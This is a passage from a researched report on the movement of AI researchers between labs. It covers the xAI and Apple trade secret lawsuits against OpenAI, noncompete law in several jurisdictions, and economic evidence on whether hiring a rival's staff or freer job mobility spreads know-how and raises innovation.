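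Lin dismissed the suit on February 24, 2026, and gave xAI three weeks to try again. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) quotes her as saying that xAI might have valid claims against "a couple of its former employees". xAI then asked for a six-month pause to look for evidence. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she refused because a plaintiff should investigate before suing.

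xAI's revised complaint centred on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was considering him. OpenAI had allegedly asked for a talk on a past project because it was behind in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Li had worked on that part of Grok 4. His slides, xAI alleged, covered its training recipes, which of them had given the best results, and problems it had found in training. That is a fair sample of what a researcher can carry, from settings to dead ends, in a single slide deck.

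Lin ended the case on June 15 with the District Court's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*. She wrote that employers routinely ask candidates about their previous work, and that the request alone does not suggest that OpenAI encouraged Li to reveal anything secret. She also found that xAI had not shown that the interviewers knew, or should have known, that they were hearing trade secrets. The first slide was marked "confidential", but Li might never have shown it or read it aloud. If he had, the interviewers could have thought the word referred to his own agreement with OpenAI to keep the recruitment private.

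Lin also held, more importantly for the spread of know-how, that merely hearing a trade secret would not have made OpenAI liable, even if the interviewers had recognised it. Under the federal act, a company has to do something to acquire a secret, and passive receipt is not enough. Using the secret would still be unlawful, but use is what the secret's owner finds hardest to prove. A lab that lets candidates talk and never asks for secrets therefore runs little risk.

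Lin ruled on xAI's allegations before the two sides had exchanged evidence, so the case did not establish whether OpenAI learned anything from the slides. Other judges are free to disagree with her.

### The separate case against Li

xAI had sued Li himself in August 2025. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of breaking his confidentiality and invention assignment agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, violating a computer access law and committing fraud. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) recounts xAI's allegation that he confessed in two meetings and in a handwritten note. Li has denied wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026), which described the case as still active in June 2026.

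Five days after xAI sued, Judge Lin issued the District Court's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). The order required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for inspection. It also barred him from taking any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing the subject with OpenAI's staff, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its confidential information. OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

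While it lasts, such an order restricts a researcher as severely as a noncompete, but this one would have let Li work once xAI had confirmed the deletion. He would presumably still have remembered the training recipes. Tishler notes that the order also hurt xAI's other case, because it kept Li from ever starting the job in which he might have used the files.

Li may face criminal charges as well. Tishler said, in comments her law firm Beck Reed Riden reproduced from Ars Technica, that anything he says in xAI's lawsuit could help the FBI, which was investigating him, while silence could count against him in the lawsuit. He invoked his right to remain silent when xAI's lawyers asked whether he had shared its secrets with OpenAI. Few researchers who hear of his position will be tempted to copy files when they leave, so cases like this may affect conduct even when the hiring company wins.

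### Apple v. OpenAI

Apple's lawsuit of July 10, 2026, concerns consumer devices rather than model training. It names OpenAI, the hardware firm OpenAI had bought (io Products), and two former Apple employees. It differs from xAI's suit mainly in its allegations about the hiring company. Apple accuses Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer and a former Apple vice president, of using Apple's internal code names when he interviewed Apple staff. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* reports that candidates were also allegedly told to bring "actual parts" for "show and tell" sessions, including batteries and circuit boards. The other employee, Chang Liu, allegedly kept an Apple laptop, found he could still reach the company's network storage, and downloaded dozens of files, including one collection of more than 1,000 pages.

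OpenAI told Fortune that it has "no interest in other companies' trade secrets", as Herrera (2026) reports in *Apple accuses OpenAI, and former design star Jony Ive's io Products firm*. OpenAI has since said it knows of no evidence that Apple's complaint has merit, and the defendants have agreed to a forensic inspection, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026).

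Apple also complains that OpenAI hired hundreds of its employees. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that the hiring is legal in California, but that OpenAI has a problem if the employees took documents and the company is using them.

Apple's case has gone better than xAI's did. In October 2026, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction against the use of its alleged secrets (Claims Journal, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*, 2026). OpenAI also had to give Apple details of its recruitment practices (AppleInsider, *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information*, 2026), the kind of evidence xAI never got to see.

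In October, OpenAI alleged that one of its former employees had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product to Apple (Law360, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*). It countersued Apple in late November (AppleInsider, *OpenAI counter-sues Apple over trade secret theft*, 2026). Davila has set the trial for July 19, 2027 (Sellers, *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI's ongoing legal battle*, 2026).

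No court has decided whether Apple's allegations are true. The equivalent at an AI lab would be an interviewer asking a candidate to bring an unreleased model's configuration files. A case closer to AI training suggests that courts would act against such conduct. In April 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction in a dispute between two companies that label data for AI developers. According to Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026), the injunction bars the defendants from using data they allegedly obtained by interviewing, and later hiring, a rival's employee.

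### Britain, Washington State and China

British courts will enforce a noncompete if it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and is no wider than reasonably necessary. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, uses noncompetes. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that six-month noncompetes were common for its researchers in Britain, including some who worked on Gemini, and that some senior people faced a year. They stayed on the payroll but could not start at a new employer, an arrangement often called garden leave. The company said that it used noncompetes selectively, because its work was sensitive.

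Garden leave gives an employer some of the protection that California law denies it, because the secrets a researcher knows may be out of date by the time the leave ends. The researcher's tacit skill and good judgment stay useful for longer, but no lab can use them during the leave.

In May 2023 the British government proposed limiting noncompetes to three months, but it lost power in 2024 without passing the necessary law. The next government published a working paper on reform in November 2025 and invited comments until February 2026. The options included a limit on length, a complete ban, and a ban only for workers below a certain salary, which would exclude most AI researchers.

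Washington State, home to Microsoft and Amazon, already has a salary threshold. Since 2020 it has voided noncompetes for workers who earn less than $100,000 a year, a figure that rises with inflation. Starr estimates that the law covers about 80 percent of workers. Nearly all AI researchers at large companies earn more than the threshold, so a court decides whether their noncompetes are reasonable and presumes that any longer than 18 months are not.

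In 2005, Kai-Fu Lee, a speech recognition expert who had founded Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, left to run Google's new Chinese research centre. Microsoft sued in Washington to enforce his one-year noncompete, and Google asked a California court to declare it void. The Washington judge let Lee recruit staff for Google but barred him from technical work on subjects such as search and speech until a trial. The companies settled before the trial began. SB 699 would strengthen a request like Google's today, but the outcome could still depend on which court acts first.

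Chinese law allows longer noncompetes than DeepMind reportedly uses. An employer can impose one for up to two years on departing senior managers, senior technical staff and others who owe it a duty of confidentiality, as long as it pays them each month during that time. If the contract does not set an amount, a worker who has kept to the noncompete can claim 30 percent of their former average monthly pay. A Chinese lab can therefore keep a senior researcher away from its domestic rivals for a fraction of their salary. Enforcing the noncompete against someone who has moved to California would be much harder.

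### The failed national ban

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, tried to extend something like California's rule to the whole United States. It proposed a ban on noncompetes in January 2023 and adopted it by three votes to two in April 2024. The rule would have banned new noncompetes for almost all workers and voided existing ones except those of senior executives, whom it defined as highly paid people in policy-making positions. Few AI researchers would have met that definition, so most researchers in Seattle or New York would have become about as free to leave as those in San Francisco.

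The ban never took effect. In August 2024, two weeks before it was due to start, a federal judge in Texas ruled that the FTC had no authority to make such a rule and set the ban aside nationwide. The FTC appealed, then dropped the appeal in September 2025 under new leadership and said it would pursue individual employers instead. State law therefore still decides whether a researcher can leave freely. Economists have gathered a good deal of evidence on whether California's rule also makes the state more innovative.

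### Why labs cannot agree to stop hiring from one another

Antitrust law forbids rival labs from agreeing not to hire each other's staff, even though such an agreement could prevent many of these disputes. Employers compete for workers much as sellers compete for customers, and a no-hire agreement keeps wages down just as price-fixing keeps prices up.

Several of Silicon Valley's largest companies made such agreements in the 2000s. In 2005 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told colleagues that Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, had called him, angry about Google's interest in the team behind Apple's web browser. Jobs had warned him, "if you hire a single one of these people that means war." Google and Apple soon agreed not to cold-call each other's employees, meaning that neither would approach people who hadn't applied for a job. When a Google recruiter broke this agreement in 2007, Jobs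 complained and Google fired the recruiter.

The US Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar in 2010 over agreements not to recruit each other's employees, and sued Lucasfilm soon afterwards. All seven settled and promised to stop. Workers then brought a class action on behalf of more than 64,000 people. Three of the companies settled their part for $20 million. The judge rejected a proposed $324.5 million settlement with Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel as too low, and approved one for $415 million in 2015.

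Even under these agreements, an Apple engineer who applied to Google could still get a job there, but many engineers never learned what a competitor would have paid them, so they had less to bargain with. A pact among today's labs to leave one another's researchers alone would be illegal for the same reason, and since 2016 the Justice Department has warned that it may prosecute such pacts as crimes. Companies may make a narrower promise if a genuine joint project needs it, such as agreeing not to recruit engineers a partner lends to the project. A lab may also decide not to recruit from a rival, as long as it has not agreed to this with anyone.

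## Does a firm that hires a rival's staff acquire the rival's knowledge?

The law lets most AI labs hire from one another, but a lab that hires a rival's researcher does not automatically learn what the rival knows. The researcher may keep quiet out of caution, or may join a team that has no use for the old lab's methods. Economists use the term "learning by hiring" for cases where a firm gains another firm's knowledge by recruiting its staff. They look for it in patents, which show whose inventions a firm builds on, and in company accounts, which show whether firms produce more after hiring from firms that know more. None of the studies below covers frontier labs alone.

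### Following inventors through their patents

A patent names its inventors and its owner, and cites earlier patents on related inventions. If an engineer appears on a patent owned by company A in 1985 and on one owned by company B in 1988, she almost certainly changed employers in between. A researcher can then count how often B's patents cite her work at A, before and after the move. If those citations rise by more than citations to similar patents whose inventors did not move, she probably brought knowledge with her.

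Patent citations are a rough measure of knowledge flows. Inventors add some to avoid lawsuits, and patent examiners add others that the inventor may never have seen. Even so, *Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2010) points to evidence that citations track real knowledge flows quite well in large samples.

In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, Almeida and Kogut (1999) examined where the patents citing important semiconductor inventions came from. In some regions, above all Silicon Valley, companies tended to build on their neighbours' inventions, but in others they did not. They then followed the holders of major patents from job to job, and found this pattern in regions where engineers often moved between nearby firms. But regions also differ in their universities, suppliers and social ties, so comparing them cannot show how much of the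 pattern comes from hiring.

A closer test is to look at the individuals who move. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, studied the patents of engineers who left American firms for foreign ones. They found that a hire was more likely to transfer knowledge under three conditions:

- The hiring firm relies less on its own earlier inventions.
- The engineer's expertise is far from what the firm already knows.
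- The engineer works outside the firm's core technology.

Geographic distance mattered much less, since moves abroad and moves within a country were about equally good for learning. In a companion paper, Song and colleagues (2003) found that chip engineers who moved from the United States to Korea or Taiwan built on their former American employers' knowledge in their later inventions.

If the same conditions hold in AI, Jumper's move to Anthropic should transfer more knowledge than Karpathy's, because biology is new to Anthropic and pre-training is its core business. Most moves between frontier labs resemble Karpathy's, in that they bring an expert in training language models to a lab that already has many. But a patent study would not count a single unpublished setting that improves the core product, and that may be what a frontier lab hopes to learn.

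### Does anyone else pick up the recruit's ideas?

Suppose ten people at one lab know how to rescue a failing training run, and one of them leaves for a rival. If she does the job herself at the new lab and teaches nobody, still only ten people can do it. The know-how has moved with her, as the reallocation view predicts, and the new lab will lose it when she leaves. If she teaches five new colleagues, the know-how has spread, as the diffusion view predicts. Fifteen people can then do it, and both labs keep the skill whatever she does next.

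Singh and Agrawal looked for this difference in patents. They took 3,976 patents from the 1980s, each with a single inventor who later moved to another firm, and paired each one with a patent from the same year and field whose inventor did not move. Then they counted how often the hiring firm cited each patent in a year. One firm rarely cites any one patent, so the table gives these counts per 1,000 patents.

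| Yearly citations by the hiring firm, per 1,000 patents | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Patents of the inventor it hired | 14.0 | 39.6 |
| Comparison patents | 5.1 | 6.1 |

Citations to the recruits' patents rose by 25.6, while citations to the comparison patents rose by 1.0. After also adjusting for patent age and calendar year, Singh and Agrawal estimated that hiring an inventor raised the firm's use of that person's earlier inventions by 202 percent. The journal version, *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), reports an increase of 219 percent.

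Even before hiring them, firms cited their future recruits almost three times as often as they cited the comparison inventors. Firms presumably hire people whose work they find useful, so some of the later citations would have occurred without the move. Using data only from the years after the move, as earlier studies did, would have produced an estimated increase of 484 percent.

To see who was doing the citing, Singh and Agrawal used 2,543 of the patents for which they could find closer matches, with similar earlier citations and inventors at a similar stage of their careers. In this group the hiring firm did not start citing the recruit more in the years just before the move, which makes it less likely that the firm was turning to the subject anyway. Citations rose by 29.6 per 1,000 patents a year, which divide as follows:

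- The recruit made 13.5 of them, or 46 percent.
- People who had already shared a patent with the recruit made 6.6, or 22 percent.
- Everyone else at the firm made 9.5, or 32 percent.

Almost half of the apparent learning was therefore the recruit carrying on with her own ideas. Her share of the citations fell slowly, remaining above a third for at least eight years after the move.

The split between the recruit's own work and that of colleagues is imprecise. If the recruit and three new colleagues patented something together, Singh and Agrawal counted it as the recruit's own work, although the colleagues had surely learned something. On the other hand, some of the collaborators may have arrived with the recruit. When Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai moved together from OpenAI to Meta, each could keep using the others' ideas without anyone already at Meta learning them.

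A firm that depends on one person for an idea has to pay that person well to stay. Singh and Agrawal suggest that the recruit may therefore collect more of the knowledge's value than the firm does. That could be one reason for offers like the $1.5 billion reported for Tulloch, though a lab might pay as much for talent alone.

Know-how that can be written into code probably spreads more easily inside an AI lab than know-how did among these inventors. Once a newcomer adds a better formula to the shared training code, it improves every later model and remains after the newcomer leaves. Singh and Agrawal's result is a better guide to know-how that doesn't stay behind in this way, such as skill at diagnosing a failing run. A researcher who stays for five months, as Zoph did in his second spell at OpenAI, may leave little of that skill behind.

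### Do firms that hire from well-informed firms produce more?

Patents cover only inventions that a firm chooses to publish. Oettl and Agrawal (2008) observe that inventors often leave part of their knowledge unwritten, and that others may need that part to use the idea. Firms rarely patent a failed experiment or a learning-rate schedule. The training recipes that xAI accused Li of showing OpenAI would have left no patent citation, even if OpenAI had used all of them.

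Productivity figures can reflect unpublished know-how, because a firm that works better should get more output from the same staff and equipment. *Job Hopping, Information Technology Spillovers, and Productivity Growth* (Tambe and Hitt, 2014) used online résumés to see which firms hired information technology (IT) workers from which others. The think tank Brookings puts the sample at several hundred thousand people, as much as a sixth of the American IT workforce over 20 years.

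They found that firms became more productive when they hired from firms that had invested heavily in IT. Over two decades, the knowledge new staff brought added 20 to 30 percent as much to productivity growth as the firms' own IT investment.

Tambe and Hitt found this pattern only for moves by IT workers. If it arose because successful firms hire from one another and would have done well anyway, moves by other kinds of workers should show it too. Tambe and Hitt also found that IT workers' moves explain most of the benefit of being located near other firms that invest heavily in IT, which fits Almeida and Kogut's results for Silicon Valley.

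The variety of recruits' previous employers also matters. Wu, Jin and Hitt (2018), in *Are All Spillovers Created Equal?*, found that firms gained substantially from hiring IT workers from a structurally diverse network of firms, but benefited little from such diversity when hiring other workers. Frontier labs recruit heavily from one another, so a newcomer may bring ideas that earlier recruits from the same lab have already shared.

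### A study of 460 million job records

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, applied Tambe and Hitt's approach to AI workers. From about 460 million American job records for 2010 to 2023, they identified 1.2 million people whose job titles or descriptions contained terms such as "machine learning" and "neural network". They mapped these people's moves among more than 16,000 firms, looking at hiring by 3,502 public companies. Of these companies, 2,189 hired at least one AI worker from elsewhere. Their recruits came from 15,964 organizations, including private companies and universities.

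For each hiring company, Wang and colleagues calculated an "AI pool", which measures how heavily its recruits' old employers were involved in AI:

$$P = \sum_i p_i \times \frac{\text{AI workers at firm } i}{\text{all workers at firm } i}$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the company's AI recruits who came from firm *i*. Suppose a company hires four AI workers, three from a firm where 10 percent of the staff work on AI and one from a firm where 2 percent do. Its pool is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2, or 8 percent. Hiring eight people in the same proportions would give the same figure.

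They then put the pool into a production function, an equation that relates a company's output to what it uses:

$$\log S = \beta_1 \log M + \beta_2 \log K + \beta_3 \log L + \beta_4 \log A + \beta_5 \log P + \text{controls} + \varepsilon$$

*S* is sales, *M* materials, *K* capital, *L* workers outside AI, *A* AI workers and *P* the AI pool. The controls cover industry, year, advertising and research spending, and *ε* is what remains unexplained. Each *β* is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when its input rises by 1 percent. The equation already includes the company's own AI staff, so *β*₅ is meant to capture the benefit of where they came from, beyond the work any AI worker would do.

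Wang and colleagues estimated *β*₅, the coefficient on the AI pool, at 0.005, compared with 0.223 for workers outside AI and 0.014 for AI workers. A company with twice the AI pool of another would therefore sell about 0.35 percent more with the same inputs. For the average company in the sample, with sales of $7.8 billion, that is about $27 million a year.

Much of the 0.005 estimate could reflect a general difference between companies that recruit AI workers and those that don't, rather than where the recruits come from. A company that hires no AI workers has a pool of zero, and zero has no logarithm, so Wang and colleagues added a tiny constant to every pool. On a logarithmic scale, this puts a company with no AI recruits very far from a company with even a few.

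#### Are AI spillovers larger than IT spillovers?

Wang and colleagues report that spillovers from AI hiring are two to three times as large as those from IT hiring, but only after adjusting for the number of workers. They put the contribution of AI spillovers at 0.5 percent and cite earlier research for an IT figure of 2 to 3 percent. AI workers make up about 0.2 percent of the workforce, and IT workers about 2 percent. Dividing each contribution by the group's share of the workforce gives 2.5 for AI and 1 to 1.5 for IT, so by these figures the AI effect is about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

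Without the adjustment, AI hiring has a smaller effect than other IT hiring. When Wang and colleagues put both into the same equation, the coefficient was 0.002 for AI and 0.005 for other IT. Each AI worker may well bring more valuable knowledge, but there are far fewer AI workers.

#### Does the old employer's organization matter?

The benefit seemed to depend on how the old employer was organized. Wang and colleagues scored the old employers on how flat their hierarchy was and how much they used the "lean startup" method, which relies on quick prototypes and controlled experiments. When they added either score to the equation, it had a positive effect (0.007 for flatness and 0.004 for lean methods), and the AI pool no longer had a detectable effect of its own. When they included both scores, only flatness still mattered.

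Wang and colleagues argue that AI workers at flat, experimental firms do a wider range of tasks, so they can adapt what they know to a new setting. They found that recruits from such firms had more varied job titles and got larger pay rises when they moved. The companies that hired them also obtained patents and trademarks at a faster rate.

Wang and colleagues define flatness as the number of employees divided by the number of levels in the hierarchy, which favors large companies. They recognize at most 12 levels, so large companies score high almost automatically. A company with 24,000 employees and all 12 levels scores 2,000, while a start-up with 40 employees and four levels scores 10. Google would score as much flatter than Thinking Machines, which doesn't match what most people mean by a flat organization. The result could simply mean that people from large companies bring more useful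 knowledge.

#### Ruling out better management

Wang and colleagues compared companies within an industry, rather than each company with its own past, because companies tend to recruit from the same places year after year. A company that has always had better managers could therefore appear to benefit from its hiring, because well-run companies may both sell more and attract people from firms that are strong in AI.

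To deal with this, they used two instruments, which are things that affect where a company hires but have no other connection with its sales. The first was how strictly courts enforced noncompetes in the states that a company's AI recruits came from, since strict enforcement makes it harder to hire people from there. The second was the average AI pool of the firms it recruited from, which depends on whom those firms had hired. The estimates of *β*₅ were 0.007 and 0.008, a little above the original 0.005.

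These results help, but both instruments still depend on which states and firms the company chose to recruit from. A company that can persuade engineers to leave California may have other strengths that raise its sales. Wang and colleagues got similar results when they excluded companies based in California, but the remaining companies could still hire from California.

### Students of leading AI scientists

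Baviskar and colleagues found higher productivity at firms that hired graduates trained by leading AI scientists. They dealt with lasting differences between firms more directly, by comparing each firm with itself over time, so a firm that had always been well managed would not distort the result. They ranked AI scientists by how often their papers were cited and took the top 0.2 percent in each of ten subfields, about 2,000 people. They then traced some 22,000 of these scientists' students and postdoctoral researchers into jobs in the United States.

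In their summary they report a gain of 8 to 13 percent. Their detailed results give a range of 6.2 to 13 percent for each doubling of the number of such graduates a firm has hired, not for one hire. Even that range looks slightly too high, because doubling an input multiplies output by 2 to the power of its coefficient. Their coefficients run from 0.062 to 0.13, which gives a rise of 4.4 to 9.4 percent.

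Ambitious graduates may also pick firms that are about to grow, a possibility that Baviskar and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out. They cite earlier work by Babina and others that linked hiring AI workers to higher output and more AI patents but found no significant effect on productivity growth. That finding and Baviskar and colleagues' result could both be right if graduates of the best laboratories know things that most AI workers do not.

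Baviskar and colleagues found that firms that obtained their first AI patent had 25 to 30 percent higher output five years later than similar firms without one. Before the patent, output had followed much the same path in both groups. Firms with more of these graduates also obtained more AI patents, so the graduates may have contributed to the growth. But the researchers measured the change from the first patent, not the first hire, so the figure does not show how output changes after a graduate arrives.

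These graduates also came from universities and not from rivals, so most of what they had learned was probably meant for publication anyway.

### From ordinary companies to frontier labs

Recruits are not a random sample of their old firm's staff. Palomeras and Melero (2010), in *Markets for Inventors*, studied inventors at IBM and found that the quality of their work helped determine who moved to another firm. A company that hires an outstanding inventor may therefore do better because of that inventor's talent, even if it learns nothing about IBM. This matters especially at frontier labs, which compete for the most accomplished researchers. If OpenAI's next model is much better, outsiders will not be able to tell whether Shazeer brought Google's methods or had a new idea.

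Frontier labs also have different things left to learn than the companies in these studies. A bank that hires its first machine learning specialists can gain a lot from methods that have been in textbooks for years. OpenAI already knows those methods, so it can learn from a Google researcher only what Google has discovered and kept secret. There is less of this secret knowledge, but each piece, such as a compute multiplier, can be worth far more.

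Both Wang et al. and Baviskar et al. measured gains only at public companies, which again leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are public, but their sales depend mostly on advertising, software and cloud services, and a better way of training a model could take years to affect those sales. A lab can also increase its sales by taking customers from the rival it hired from. In a production function, that would appear as a productivity gain even if the two companies together knew no more than before.

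## Do places where workers can leave freely innovate more?

When a worker moves to a rival, the new employer's gain may come at the old employer's expense. Comparing whole regions helps to separate such gains from real advances, because the two companies are often in the same region, where the gain and the loss cancel out. If movement only reallocated know-how, a region where people changed jobs freely would invent no more than one where they could not. Economists first compared Silicon Valley with Boston, and more recently they have tracked American states whose courts or legislatures changed the rules on noncompetes.

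### Silicon Valley and Route 128

In the 1970s, the two main centers of American electronics were Silicon Valley and the towns along Route 128, a highway around Boston. Both ran into trouble in the 1980s, but Silicon Valley recovered and Boston's minicomputer makers mostly did not. AnnaLee Saxenian's *Regional Advantage* (1994) traced the difference to how companies in the two places worked. The big Massachusetts companies did most things in-house, kept their plans secret and expected employees to stay. Silicon Valley's engineers often moved between companies, swapped advice with friends at competitors and left to found start-ups, so good ideas soon reached people who could use them.

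Ronald Gilson, a law professor, proposed a legal cause in 1999. Massachusetts courts enforced noncompetes, so an engineer who left might have to wait to join a rival while their know-how went out of date. California courts did not, so companies there could not stop departing employees from taking know-how to rivals, and they adapted to it. In Gilson's account, the job-hopping that Saxenian described grew out of a rule that California had adopted long before it had a technology industry.

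In 2006, Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer checked whether Silicon Valley's engineers really changed jobs more often. They used a monthly government survey that asks people whether they still work for the same employer. College-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed jobs more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Those in California's other computer clusters changed jobs about as often as those in Silicon Valley, which suggests a statewide cause, such as the law. But outside the computer industry, Californians changed jobs no more often than other Americans, although the same law covers them.

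Fallick and his colleagues argue that job-hopping is useful mainly in industries like computing, where nobody knows in advance which company will have the best design. Once the best design is clear, people can quickly move to the company that has it. If they are right, this movement can speed up a field even if nobody passes on any know-how.

With only two regions to compare, any other difference between them could be the cause. Jonathan Barnett and Ted Sichelman, two law professors who defended noncompetes in a 2020 article, argue that Silicon Valley pulled ahead mainly because personal computers displaced the minicomputers in which Boston specialized. They cite accounts from the 1970s and 1980s of plenty of job-hopping and spin-offs along Route 128 too. California's rule against noncompetes had exceptions at the time, and companies there could keep people in other ways, such as long contracts,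 deferred pay and trade secret lawsuits. Boston's decline was also fairly short, and the area is still a major center, especially for the life sciences.

The survey data cannot settle this dispute, because they begin in the mid-1990s, after Silicon Valley had pulled ahead. Gilson himself had warned that a rule that suited Silicon Valley might not suit other industries.

Comparing more places does not help much either. In *Innovation through Labor Mobility*, Reinmuth and Rockall (2024) found more patents in states where companies can enforce noncompetes more easily. Noncompetes may help innovation, but innovative companies may also prefer states that protect them. A better test would be to study a state that changes its noncompete rule while little else about it changes.

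### Michigan and Hawaii

In 1985, Michigan's legislature repealed a 1905 law that had banned noncompetes, apparently without meaning to, as part of a wider antitrust reform. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) used patents to follow inventors from job to job. They compared the change in how often inventors moved in Michigan with the change over the same years in other states that did not enforce noncompetes, a method known as difference-in-differences. If moves fell by 15 percent in Michigan and by 5 percent elsewhere, the method would attribute only 10 points of Michigan's fall to the repeal, because whatever caused the 5 percent fall elsewhere was presumably at work in Michigan too.

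Marx and his colleagues found that Michigan's inventors became less likely to change employers. The decline was larger for inventors with skills specific to their company and for those in narrow technical fields.

The earlier studies measured movement rather than invention, and later work on Michigan gives a mixed picture. Marx, Singh and Fleming found in 2015 that more inventors left the state after the law changed, so some of the inventions Michigan lost may have appeared elsewhere. Gerald Carlino (2021) found no fall in the startup rate and a rise in high-quality mechanical patents, the most important kind in Michigan. Detroit's carmakers were also in upheaval in these years, which makes the law's effect hard to isolate.

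Hawaii banned noncompetes for workers at technology companies in 2015. *A Review of the Economic Evidence on Noncompete Agreements*, by Monahova and Foreman, reports that these workers' mobility rose by 11 percent. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, found that the number of technology establishments rose by 10.2 percent. When Oregon exempted only low-wage workers from noncompetes, the number of establishments did not change significantly. Skilled workers' freedom to leave may therefore matter more for new businesses than low-wage workers' freedom does. However, the number of establishments doesn't measure invention, and Hawaii's technology industry is small.

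### Every change in state law from 1991 to 2014

Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) assembled the broadest evidence in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*. They started from all 73 changes that American states made to their noncompete rules between 1991 and 2014.

They compared the changes using a score for how readily a state's courts will uphold a noncompete. The score comes from *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility* (Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz, 2025), which found that making noncompetes easier to enforce reduces workers' pay and movement between jobs. It runs from 0 to 1 and combines ratings on seven legal questions, such as whether a court may rewrite an overly broad noncompete to make it enforceable. In 2002, for example, a Virginia judge held that an employer could not impose a noncompete on existing staff merely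 by letting them keep their jobs, and the state's rating on that question fell from 8 to 3 out of 10.

Judges made about 90% of the changes to states' noncompete rules, which makes it easier to tell what effect the changes had. A legislature might loosen its rules because the state's technology industry is struggling, and the industry's later results would then reflect those troubles as well as the law. A judge, by contrast, is settling a dispute between one employer and one former employee. Only about one noncompete lawsuit in 200 changes a state's rules, so the timing of these changes has little to do with the local economy.

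Johnson and colleagues looked at each state's first change, as long as it came between 1995 and 2004 and the state did not later reverse it. This gave them four years of patents before the change and ten years after it. They compared 15 such states with 11 states whose rules never changed, and gave more weight to patents that later patents cited often. The estimated effect takes this form:

$$\frac{\text{patents under the new rule}}{\text{patents under the old rule}} = e^{\beta\,\Delta E}$$

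Here Δ*E* is the change in the state's score and *β* is the number they estimated, after allowing for what happened in the comparison states. Within a given technology, *β* was −2.56. The average change in the score was 0.08, and *e* to the power of −2.56 × 0.08 is about 0.81, so a typical tightening of the rules reduced patents by about 18 percent. Counting all of a state's patents together, the fall was about 16 percent. Before the law changed, the two groups of states had followed similar paths. Afterwards a gap opened slowly and was still growing ten years later.

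Stricter rules were associated with fewer patents in ten of the 15 states, almost no difference in three, and more patents in two. One of those two was Alaska, where inventors file very few patents.

An effect of 16 to 18 percent is surprisingly large for what were often technical rulings. Johnson and colleagues compare it to the effect of a 10 percent rise in the after-tax cost of research and development (R&D). The estimate for companies listed on the stock market is even larger, at 27 percent for a simple count of patents and 32 percent when highly cited patents get more weight. Effects this large are a reason to check the results against other studies.

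### A second estimate, and how both changed

Reinmuth and Rockall first studied a single state, Ohio. In March 2004, its Supreme Court considered the same question as the judge in Virginia and gave the opposite answer. Employers could now ask existing staff to sign a noncompete in return for only continued employment. To estimate what would have happened without the ruling, Reinmuth and Rockall built a "synthetic Ohio", a weighted mix of states that hadn't changed their rules and whose combined patenting had matched Ohio's before the ruling. Afterward, Ohio's patenting fell behind the synthetic Ohio's.

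Until 2004, business-software inventors' moves between employers within Ohio rose and fell along with their moves into and out of the state. Then the moves within Ohio dropped sharply below the others. Most noncompetes cover only a limited area, so one would expect this pattern if the cause was the ruling rather than, say, a slump in the software industry.

Reinmuth and Rockall examined 26 changes in state law between 1991 and 2016, of which 17 made noncompetes easier to enforce and nine made them harder to enforce. After five years, a typical increase in enforceability had reduced patents by 13 percent.

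Both teams have since revised their papers. The first version of the Johnson paper, *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, put the fall at 16 to 19 percent. The economist Liyan Shi discussed that version at a conference. In *Discussion of Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, Shi (2023) pointed out that its measure of investment mixed R&D with a share of general overheads, so R&D itself might have fallen. She also asked for evidence on inventors' moves, since the paper covered only workers in general. The December 2024 revision measures R&D alone, finds that it rises, and adds an estimate for inventors. Johnson and colleagues also counted the law changes again, though a footnote still uses the old total of 82.

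| Version | Fall in patents | Fall in inventors' moves |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues, first version | 16–19% | not measured |
| Johnson and colleagues, December 2024 | 16–18% | 3.5% |
| Reinmuth and Rockall, May 2024 | 13% | 22% |
| Reinmuth and Rockall, later summary | 14% | 31% |

The estimates for patents have barely changed, but those for inventors' moves differ widely. Both papers have newer versions whose abstracts contain the same conclusions but no figures. Johnson and colleagues last revised theirs in January 2026. Reinmuth and Rockall revised theirs in November 2025 under the title *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, and in April 2026 the American Economic Association published their data and code, so other economists can check the result.

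The two studies' agreement on patents is only partly independent confirmation, because both used the same legal scoring system, the same patent records and many of the same law changes. A mistake in any of these would affect both studies. The second study does show that the result holds with a different statistical method, a different selection of states and a simple count of patents.

### Did the inventions only move to another state?

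If inventors moved from Ohio to California and patented the same ideas there, Ohio's loss would not slow American innovation. This is the reallocation view applied to states, and it is plausible because inventors did leave Michigan.

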